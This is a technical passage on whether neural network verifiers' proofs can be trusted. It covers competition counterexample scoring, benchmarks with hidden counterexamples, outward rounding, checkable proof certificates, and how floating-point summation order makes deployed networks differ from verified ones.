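A simple defence against this failure is to perturb the network's weights slightly. Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, which did not affect the network's accuracy. The change removed the hidden behaviour in about half of the trials. In a trial where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. The researchers expected other numerical failures to be possible, and nothing suggests that the same defence would work against those.

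### Replaying counterexamples in the competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP check every counterexample by running its input through the network with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. They ignore the output that the tool reports. When two tools disagree, the UNSAT answer stands unless the tool that returned SAT supplies a valid counterexample.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, a difficulty the organisers had not seen before with this procedure. The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order may differ between hardware. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so a property requiring the sum never to exceed 0.6 is violated only in the first order.

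Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, while the second also accepted one that came within 0.000001 of violating it. The counts below include wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples in the main track. The last column gives the results from 2026, when the rules and many of the queries were different.

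| Tool | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |

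The more lenient rule produced more errors because every extra counterexample it accepted could overturn another tool's UNSAT answer. Each tool lost one credited UNSAT answer for every error added to its count. SobolBox, for instance, dropped from 1,122 credited UNSAT answers to 740.

Both 2025 columns can miscount false proofs. Under zero tolerance, a false proof can go undetected because its counterexample narrowly fails on the organisers' machine. Under the looser rule, a true proof can count as wrong. For example, suppose a tool correctly proves that y stays below 2.0000005. The input (1, 0) comes within the tolerance of violating that claim, so the looser rule would accept it as a counterexample and penalise the tool for its correct UNSAT answer.

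Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. If its output exactly violates the property in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, the counterexample counts as correct and can overturn an UNSAT answer. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't overturn other tools' answers. With the claim about 2.0000005, a tool that returns (1, 0) and a tool that returns UNSAT would both get full points, although only the second is right. The rule makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how that version of ONNX Runtime rounds.

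The largest number in the table is Agate's and has little to do with soundness. Agate is a new verifier written by one developer, and a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples for submission made many of them invalid. A user who replayed them would have noticed the problem immediately.

### UNSAT answers that nobody contradicts

The competition treats an UNSAT answer as correct unless some tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can earn points without proving anything. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on evenly spread sample points, uses optimisation to look for higher and lower outputs, and returns UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The range is based only on outputs the tool has computed, so it may be too narrow, and the tool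 could miss a spike between sample points.

A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A false UNSAT answer that nobody refutes scores the same 10 points as a proof, so guessing UNSAT raises the expected score if more than 15 in 16 guesses go unrefuted. NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Competition results therefore can't be read as a set of proofs without knowing which method produced each answer.

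Comparing tools works best when they disagree and one of them has a counterexample. It can't settle a query that only one verifier can handle, as with Marabou and the transformers. Agreement is also weak evidence if the tools share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds, so one bug in the library can make all three produce the same false proof.

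A verifier can also test its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the observed values lie within its computed bounds. In the worked example, this would quickly expose the faulty upper bound of 0.7, but probably not the one of 1.99, because a thousand random samples would have about a 2.5% chance of hitting the part of the square where the value exceeds 1.99.

### Queries with known answers

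A tester can instead give a verifier queries whose answers are already known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark for this purpose. It consists of 3-SAT problems written as networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. In each network, one output reaches 1 if the inputs encode a satisfying assignment, and a second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The query requires the second output to be at most 0, so that only inputs of 0 and 1 are allowed.

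The benchmark is sensitive to rounding because its solutions are isolated points at the corners of the input box. Bounds that are slightly too tight can remove every solution, and the solver then returns UNSAT for a satisfiable formula.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on SAT ReLU using a MILP solver combined with attacks, the quick searches for a counterexample that many verifiers run first. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot reran nine of the SAT ReLU queries with attacks switched off and each tool's other settings left at their defaults. α,β-CROWN's default branch and bound returned UNSAT for two satisfiable queries on a CPU and for one of them on a GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT got the same two queries wrong. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, though they did not trace them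 to a particular operation.

With attacks switched on, a verifier can find the counterexample before its faulty proof procedure starts, and the test then gives no information about that procedure. SoundnessBench avoids this by hiding its counterexamples from attacks. Zhou and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels, and for half of them chose a nearby point that the network should misclassify. Each coordinate of this point differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the allowed change.
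2. They trained the network to misclassify the chosen points, but only by a small margin, because large margins made the points easier to find.
3. During the same training, they attacked the network repeatedly and taught it to classify every input that the attacks found correctly. The training kept the results of the last 300 attacks on each example, since correcting one weak spot tended to reopen others.
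4. They ran much stronger attacks on the finished network and removed every query for which these found a counterexample.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every answer is SAT. The competition uses a version without ordinary queries, so every instance has a counterexample and any UNSAT answer is wrong.

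Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, and caught three of them:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting ReLUs, 7 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting ReLUs, 4 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
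| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values in each window with their mean. The library always computed bounds as if the window moved by its own width, so that windows never overlapped, and gave no warning when a network used a different step. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in their tool's interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause remained unknown.

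### What a clean result is worth

A verifier passes SoundnessBench by not returning UNSAT, so it can pass by running out of time. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims about the pooling and tanh networks, but they also failed to prove any of the ordinary queries about them. Neither tool accepts the vision transformers. The absence of false claims from these tools on the networks where the other verifiers made them is therefore weak evidence that their proofs are reliable. The evidence is better for ReLU networks without pooling, where both tools proved some of the ordinary queries for every design and still made no false claims.

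Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error has to be before the benchmark detects it, by deliberately damaging α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four convolutional networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input region and all the intermediate bounds by a fixed proportion. Cutting the input region by more than 2% leaves the planted counterexample outside it, but neither tool produced a false proof until the cut reached 26%, and on one network the cut had to reach about half.

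In the other experiment, the damaged verifier randomly discarded some of the cases it created when splitting. No false proof appeared until it discarded at least 38% of them. This is probably because each split replaces one case with two. If the verifier discards fewer than half of the new cases, the tree tends to keep growing, and the run times out before the verifier can return an answer.

These thresholds are much larger than rounding errors. A verifier could make every bound 10% too narrow, which would make its proofs unsound, and still pass on these four networks. The tests are good at finding large mistakes in how a verifier handles a particular type of layer, and the pooling bug shows that even leading tools can have such mistakes. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a verifier's next UNSAT answer is correct.

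### Rounding outward

A well-known remedy for rounding errors is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a program works with three decimals and adds ⅓ three times. Ordinary rounding gives 0.999, which would lead the program to conclude wrongly that the sum never reaches 1. With outward rounding, the program stores ⅓ as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334 and gets a sum between 0.999 and 1.002, which contains the true value, 1. The result is less precise, however, so the program can no longer rule out a sum of 1.001.

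PyRAT rounds outward when it runs on a CPU. Its GPU version lacks the guarantee because it uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library that can't control the direction of rounding. The CPU version is slow because it keeps switching the processor's rounding mode. In Tsao and Talbot's test, it gave no wrong answers but settled only one of the nine queries within five minutes. PyRAT's developers ran it on a CPU machine in the 2025 competition and on a machine with a GPU in 2026.

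Tsao and Talbot propose borrowing more from continuous constraint programming, a field that has used outward rounding for decades. Its solvers keep an interval for every variable and use each constraint to narrow them, working both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. On the worked query, this is enough to finish without any splitting:

1. If y is at least 2.5 and neither neuron can exceed 2, each neuron must output at least 0.5. Both sums are then at least 0.5 too.
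2. Since x₁ is at most 1, this limits x₂ to between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither sum can now exceed 1.5.
3. Each neuron must therefore output at least 1, which leaves x₂ = 0 as the only possibility.
4. With x₂ = 0, neither neuron can exceed 1, so y is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, and the query is UNSAT.

Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi and the interval solver IBEX the same six equations in six unknown angles. IBEX returned 16 small boxes, each guaranteed to contain a true solution. For three of the six angles, Gurobi's value lay outside the closest box by at most a few hundred-trillionths, far less than Gurobi's tolerance. The equations contain sines and cosines, unlike the MILP encoding of a ReLU network. The experiment shows that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it isn't an example of a false UNSAT answer.

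Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs. If it can't rule out a box of inputs and finds no counterexample at its midpoint, it cuts the box in half. Once a box is narrower than a millionth, JET stops splitting it and returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere. JET gave no wrong answers on the nine SAT ReLU queries, but it settled only two of them. It answered SAT on both, so the experiment didn't test any of JET's UNSAT proofs.

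Even when outward rounding works perfectly, it only guarantees bounds for the real-arithmetic network. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds may not contain the deployed network's output. Outward rounding also would not have prevented the pooling bug, because it can't correct bounds computed for the wrong layer. To catch such a mistake in a particular UNSAT answer, the user needs a proof certificate and a separate program that interprets the layer correctly.

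## Checking a proof without trusting the solver

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer covers every input in the region, which is too many to run. To make an UNSAT answer checkable, the solver produces a proof certificate that records why each case of its search failed. A much smaller program, the proof checker, then verifies each reason. If they all hold, the answer can be trusted even if the solver made rounding errors or had a bug.

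A proof of UNSAT can also be far longer than a counterexample, since it usually follows the whole search tree. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a method for always producing short UNSAT proofs would establish that NP = coNP. This equality, which may not hold, would mean that every problem with short proofs for its "yes" answers also has short proofs for its "no" answers.

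### Farkas' lemma on one leaf

The tree for the worked query, y ≥ 2.5, has three leaves. In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

Farkas' lemma turns this argument into a list of numbers. It states that a set of linear constraints has no solution exactly when some combination of them is an obvious falsehood, such as −0.5 ≥ 0. To combine the constraints, multiply each equation by any number and each inequality by a number that isn't negative, then add up the results. The multipliers are the certificate. For this leaf, they are:

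| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0 | −1 | −h₁ + x₁ + x₂ |
| h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | −1 | −h₂ + x₁ − x₂ |
| y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 | −1 | −y + h₁ + h₂ |
| 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 − 2x₁ |
| y − 2.5 ≥ 0 | 1 | y − 2.5 |

In the last column every variable cancels, leaving a total of −0.5. If the leaf had a solution, that total would have to be at least 0, so the leaf has no solution. A checker relies only on this half of the lemma. The other half guarantees that whenever a leaf has no solution, suitable multipliers exist for the solver to find.

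Checking the multipliers takes one pass through the constraints, even when finding them takes a lot of work. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers have to be nonzero.

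Marabou's certificates are shorter still, because they contain multipliers only for the equations. In the example, combining the equations with those three multipliers gives 2x₁ − y = 0. The checker then looks up the bounds on x₁ and y itself. With those bounds, the left-hand side is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it can't be zero.

A proof in this format can also remain valid despite some rounding in the solver, as long as the checker does its own arithmetic correctly. Suppose the third multiplier comes out as −1.01 instead of −1. The variables h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel, and the combination is 2x₁ − 1.01y + 0.01h₁ + 0.01h₂ = 0. Since neither neuron can exceed 2, the left-hand side is at most −0.485, so it still cannot equal 0.

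### From three leaves to a proof tree

The leaf where h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive works the same way. There y = x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, which again falls short by 0.5.

The remaining leaf, where h₁ is inactive, needs an extra step. The solver closed it without splitting on h₂, so the linear constraints there require only that h₂ is at least 0 and at least x₁ − x₂. They allow x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₂ = 2.5, which satisfies y ≥ 2.5. But the ReLU's input is at most 2, so its output h₂ must also be at most 2. Isac and colleagues call such a step a lemma. The certificate has to name the rule the solver used, which must be on the checker's fixed list, and give multipliers that justify the bound on the input. Once the checker has accepted h₂ ≤ 2, the equation y = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = 0 contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

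To accept the whole tree, a checker must confirm four things:

- At the root, the constraints are those of the original query.
- At each split, the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU that the query contains, and both are present.
- Each lemma follows from a permitted rule and from bounds already established on that branch.
- At each leaf, the multipliers give a contradiction under the constraints collected on the way down.

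The second check ensures that the cases are exhaustive. Every input of a ReLU is at most 0 or at least 0, so any solution to the query would fall in one of the two branches. If the branches instead covered inputs at most −0.1 and inputs at least 0.1, every leaf might have a valid contradiction even though the solver never examined the values in between.

The solver in the earlier example wrongly closed the "both active" leaf, which contained a solution. It could not get a certificate past the checker, because it would need multipliers for that leaf and none exist. If it left the leaf out, the checker would find a split with a missing branch. Tests with hidden counterexamples are much less sensitive. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged verifiers, which could then discard more than a third of their cases without the tests detecting it.

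### Marabou's first proofs

Marabou's linear solver adds multiples of equations together, and Isac and colleagues modified it to record those multiples. Whenever it tightens a bound, it stores the combination of equations that justifies the new value. A single run can tighten bounds thousands of times, so a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. It updates both lists at each step so that they always refer to the bounds given at the start of the case or added by a lemma. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives the certificate for the leaf.

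The method was tested on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be UNSAT. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed for 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, spread over 16 of the 113 queries.

Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it proved every one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's conclusions were therefore correct, but the proofs it recorded for these leaves were flawed, probably because of rounding. This suggests that general SMT solvers, which mostly failed on whole ACAS Xu queries in 2017, can be used after a faster verifier has split the problem into leaves, to settle the few where the verifier's arithmetic went wrong.

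The 5.7% probably understates the slowdown in practice. Isac and colleagues switched off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods for the experiment because those methods couldn't yet produce proofs. Anyone who normally relies on them would also lose the speed they provide.

They proposed to trust the checker because it is simple. It walks through a tree, adds up rows of numbers, and never has to divide. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++, and computes in floating point. Rounding could therefore produce a false contradiction. For example, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 is zero, but 64-bit arithmetic gives about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which a checker that looks for a negative total would accept.

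### A checker with its own proof

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced the C++ program with one that computes exactly and that they proved correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could run the same code they had verified.

They prove that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. Their proof works up the tree from the leaves. For a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which took nearly 200 lines in Imandra, including supporting lemmas. For a split, it shows that any solution to the parent's constraints also satisfies those of at least one branch. Marabou sometimes splits the range of a single variable at some number k instead of splitting a ReLU, and the proof also covers that case.

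They ran the checker on proofs about two small networks. Times are averages per query.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou, solving | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof, but the exact Imandra checker took more than four times as long as the original solving and, on the first benchmark, about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of this to Imandra's lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search, and expect better data structures to help. They also left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more and turned off Marabou's ReLU lemmas, which the Imandra checker doesn't handle, so the checker with the strongest guarantee has so far worked only on small proofs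 produced without those lemmas.

### Proofs from the faster verifiers

The verifiers that win competitions don't use Marabou's simplex procedure, so they have no such lists of multipliers to export. What they do have in common is a tree of active and inactive cases. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, built a format called APTP around that tree, and adapted both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to produce it. Apart from declarations and the query itself, the proof for the worked example would be three lines long, one for each leaf:

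```
(assert (or
  (and (<  N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (<  N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The format records which cases the verifier closed but not why they have no solution, so the checker has to work that out again. It reads the weights from the ONNX file, writes each leaf as a MILP problem, and uses Gurobi to determine whether the problem has a solution. This can be hard. In proofs from NeuralSAT's best configuration, the problems had an average of 601 undecided ReLUs, so Gurobi may have to branch further.

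Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 400 robustness properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. They allowed a total of 1,000 seconds for solving each query and checking its proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 queries, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. On the convolutional networks, NeuralSAT completed 177 and Marabou completed 1. Part of the gap comes from Marabou's slower solving, since these figures cover both solving and checking. The new checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its configuration.

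α,β-CROWN's proofs had 230 leaves on average and NeuralSAT's had 95, but NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check. Duong and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fastest settings while a network is changing, then rerun the verifier with settings that produce easy-to-check proofs.

The checker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 in each verifier, but it also depends on Gurobi, a large program that uses rounded arithmetic. A separate checker should catch a verifier that computes wrong bounds or skips a case. It protects much less against rounding errors inside the MILP solver, like those behind MIPVerify's false proofs. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, so it and its checker could fail in the same way. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. That would help with ordinary bugs, but Zombori and colleagues got the same kind of false proof from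 all three MILP solvers they tried.

Exact certificates could close this gap. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes that the solver export its multipliers as fractions, so that a checker can do the arithmetic without rounding. One kind of certificate shows that a set of constraints is contradictory, and another shows that a new bound or cut follows from established constraints, so the proof can reuse it. For a leaf with hundreds of undecided ReLUs, however, a single list of multipliers is enough only if some linear relaxation already rules out the leaf. Otherwise, the solver must also record its further splits.

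### Making proofs smaller

Proofs often contain unnecessary steps. For example, a solver may record a lemma about h₃ before it finds a contradiction that involves only h₁ and h₂. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove facts that the final contradiction doesn't need, and reports that this cuts the size of Marabou's proofs by 37% to 82%.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the network and splitting the proof into two parts. One part shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that every output of the original network is also a possible output of the smaller one.

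In the worked example, one could replace h₂ with an unknown number p between 0 and 2, so that y = h₁ + p. The smaller network has one ReLU, and its output can't exceed 4. If the property were y < 4.5, an existing proof-producing verifier could handle the first part, proving that the smaller network satisfies the property. The second part would prove that h₂ always lies between 0 and 2. The smaller network is too loose to prove the actual property, y < 2.5, so the method would have to put h₂ back.

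CORA, a verifier, shrinks a network by merging neurons with similar ranges. Elboher and colleagues pass the smaller network to Marabou. They present this as work in progress and report no measurements. Their example shows why the translation into constraints needs a check. When they merge three neurons, the correction to the output's bias lies between −0.55 and −0.45. But in the constraints for Marabou, they use −0.05 to 0.45, which is the range they calculated for the output itself. Even a correct proof about those constraints would not reliably establish anything about the original network.

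### Checking certificates in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of the mathematics people write in it. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, uses Lean to define the network, the meaning of each layer and the checker in one language. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can supply a certificate with each neuron's range, its bounding lines and the α and β values used to compute them. The checker repeats the calculation for each layer and accepts the certificate only if the results agree.

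Bound propagation inside Lean proved six of 30 robustness queries about classifiers of handwritten digits. An outside program with stronger bounds proved 13, but these become TorchLean results only after the Lean checker replays the exported bounds, and the published comparison includes no such replay. The Lean run took 14 to 23 seconds, depending on the method, and the outside program took about 8.

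Even the six depend on more than Lean's kernel. To save time, the run used the ordinary floating-point numbers of Lean's runtime, whose arithmetic the kernel can't check. A Python script also converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into the format the Lean program reads. TorchLean does include a floating-point model defined inside Lean, and George and colleagues list the faster alternatives as assumptions.

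George and colleagues cite tools from 2023 for importing networks into Isabelle, another proof assistant, and proving properties about them. Desmartin and colleagues hope that theorem provers will eventually call neural network verifiers as routinely as many already call SMT solvers, and check the certificates the verifiers return. A user could then combine a result about a network with a proof about the machine it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) pursues this goal without tying it to one prover.

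### Verifying the verifier instead

An alternative to certificates is to prove the verifier itself correct once. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool such as Marabou, a large library that runs on several platforms and keeps changing. It is more realistic for a small program that uses a simple method.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written and proved correct in Dafny. It calculates how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the top score's lead is larger than any other score could make up within the permitted input distance, the classification is robust.

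In the worked network, the first layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most √2. The ReLU never increases distances, and adding h₁ and h₂ multiplies them by at most √2 again. The output y therefore changes by at most twice the distance the input moves, so moving the input by 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2. This proof needs no search tree, but for deep networks the product of the factors is often much too large to prove anything useful.

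Earlier programs also miscalculated the factors. Many used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its true factor is 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.84, then 1.96, and approaches 2 from below. If the program stops early, its factor is too small and it may certify an input that isn't robust. Tobler and colleagues had to use a method that gives an upper bound, because otherwise the Dafny proof would have failed. But the proof assumes real arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out false certificates for a network that rounds.

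For verifiers based on bound propagation, another option is to prove only that the rules they apply to each layer are sound. An abstract for a talk at SPLASH (2025), a programming languages conference, says that experts write such proofs by hand and presents a way to automate them. Such a proof would catch a rule whose upper line dips below the ReLU, but not a program that applies the right rule to the wrong window of an image, as the auto_LiRPA library did.

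### What an accepted proof still rests on

A certificate takes the solver's search out of the trusted base, but other software remains, and it differs from one checker to the next.

| Checker | Arithmetic | Other software that has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Floating point | The C++ checker, Marabou's preprocessing |
| Imandra | Exact | Imandra, the code that builds the query, Marabou's preprocessing |
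| APTP | Gurobi's floating point | The Python checker, Gurobi |
| TorchLean, on the 30 queries | Lean's runtime floating point | The Python converter, Lean's compiler |

The Imandra theorem starts from a table of equations, a list of ReLUs and a lower and upper bound for every variable. Marabou's code produces all of these from the network file. If the code misreads the step size of a pooling layer, the table describes a different network and the certificate proves something about that network. The APTP checker is less vulnerable to such errors because it reads the ONNX file itself and would have to make the same mistake as the verifier to miss them. Both programs still have to interpret each ONNX operator correctly, and the format doesn't define the correct interpretation.

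The starting bounds are a particular weakness because Marabou calculates them before the proof begins, by propagating the input region through the network. Suppose a bug sets the upper bound of both h₁ and h₂ to 0.7, as in the earlier example. The query y ≥ 1.5 then contradicts y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4. The certificate is a single multiplier for one equation, with no splits. Given those bounds, an exact checker would correctly accept it, even though the network outputs 2 at (1, 0). A safer checker would take only the input and output bounds from the query and require a proof of all the others.

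Preprocessing causes a second problem when it settles the query by itself. In the tests with Imandra, Marabou sometimes found a contradiction before it started recording the proof, and returned UNSAT without one. These may well be the easiest queries, but the user still has to trust the solver's answer.

Even with exact arithmetic, a checker confirms the property only for the numbers in the proof file, which may differ from the network's weights. For example, a 32-bit floating-point weight can't be exactly 0.1, and the nearest value is about 0.1000000015. If the verifier wrote that weight to the file as "0.1", the checker would confirm the property for a slightly different network. Writing each stored number as an exact fraction avoids this.

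Many networks have no checkable proofs. Marabou's original proofs cover only piecewise-linear activations, and Isac and colleagues left sigmoid and tanh for future work. The Imandra checker accepts only ReLUs. The APTP checker handles fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not ResNets, a common design with connections that skip layers, though Duong and colleagues consider this an engineering limitation. None of the three can check ACT's 200 UNSAT answers about vision transformers.

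VNN-COMP aims eventually to require proofs for UNSAT answers, as it already requires counterexamples for SAT answers. This would need a common proof format, but the current candidates store very different information. Marabou's proofs contain multipliers for every leaf, while APTP proofs contain only the cases. It would also need a checker fast enough to handle the number of proofs submitted. The Imandra checker averaged roughly 25 seconds per proof on its two small networks, and at that rate one machine would need nearly seven hours to check a thousand proofs.

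## Testing whether the proof holds for the deployed network

If a solver proves a property, an exact checker accepts the certificate, and the query and encoding are correct, then the property holds for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It may still fail for the deployed network, because rounding makes that network a slightly different function.

The worked network shows how this can happen. In exact arithmetic, its output, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5/2²⁶ (about 0.00000007), 32-bit arithmetic rounds the first sum up to 1 + 2⁻²³ and the second up to 1 − 2⁻²⁴. If the machine also adds the two ReLU outputs in 32 bits, the total rounds back to exactly 2. If it uses 64 bits for that last addition, y is about 2.00000006, which violates the proved claim y ≤ 2. The weaker property y < 2.5 still holds,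 because rounding would have to add almost 0.5 to violate it.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number ("single precision") has 24 binary digits of precision. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, it can represent only even whole numbers. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. A 64-bit number ("double precision") has enough digits to keep the 1, so the result is 1. If the terms are reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, both formats give 1.

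A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, and the machine can group them in an enormous number of ways. Ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Every grouping gives the same total in real arithmetic, but the totals may differ in floating point.

Rounding can also create ties. Scores of 1 and 1 − 10⁻⁹ differ in real arithmetic, but both become 1 in single precision, so the chosen class depends on how the software breaks ties. Conversely, Cordeiro and colleagues note that a counterexample for the real-arithmetic network may not be one for the deployed network, which has happened on some of the competition's benchmarks.

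### What determines the order

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that an ONNX model file doesn't specify the order of the additions inside an operation. The hardware and the software that runs the network determine that order, often while the network is running.

How many numbers a processor adds at once depends on the chip. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the software also selects a routine to suit the processor it runs on. It also cites the documentation for cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines, which does not guarantee bit-identical results across GPU architectures.

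The library matters because several algorithms can compute the same operation. A convolution can run as a plain loop, a matrix multiplication, Winograd's method or a Fourier transform. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which GPU software switched between such algorithms unpredictably. They report that PyTorch lets users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime, which VNN-COMP uses to check counterexamples, does not.

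Batch size, the number of inputs that the machine processes together, can also affect the result. With only a few inputs, a GPU may divide each sum among several processing units to keep them all busy, whereas a larger batch keeps them busy without dividing the sums. *CoRun* (2026) describes how this changes the grouping of the additions for an input that has not itself changed. On a shared server, other people's requests can therefore alter the last digits of a network's output. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) identifies GPU code in which the batch size determines how many parts each sum is divided into. According to *The Integer Alibi* (2026), earlier experiments found that batch size, number format, and the number and type of GPUs all changed language models' answers, even though the models always picked the highest-scoring next word.

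Some operations can give different results from run to run, even on one machine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operator that puts values back into the positions they came from. When the list of positions contained repeats, Nvidia hardware gave the same output every time, while AMD hardware gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs.

Operators of such systems can force a fixed order, but this makes the systems slower. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving language models, cuts throughput by up to 52% for Llama-3 models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

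### Sound for which network?

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-arithmetic network, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the deployed network. When the order of additions can vary between runs, a single input has several possible outputs, and practical soundness requires a proved property to hold for all of them.

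Exact arithmetic in the verifier helps only with theoretical soundness. Suppose a network outputs the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the property is that the output is at least 1. An exact verifier proves the property because the true sum is 1, but the network deployed in single precision outputs 0. The proof is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, so more precision in the verifier would not make it hold for the deployed network.

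Szász and colleagues proved that the wider ranges produced by outward rounding cover the deployed network's rounding too, if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and format as the network. They also proved that if the network may use any order, the computed range misses a possible output for some sums.

Their proof uses the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴. Every step is exact when the numbers are added from left to right in single precision, so interval arithmetic does not widen its bounds and returns the single value 2²⁴ + 2. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 and ends with 2²⁴, which is outside the verifier's range.

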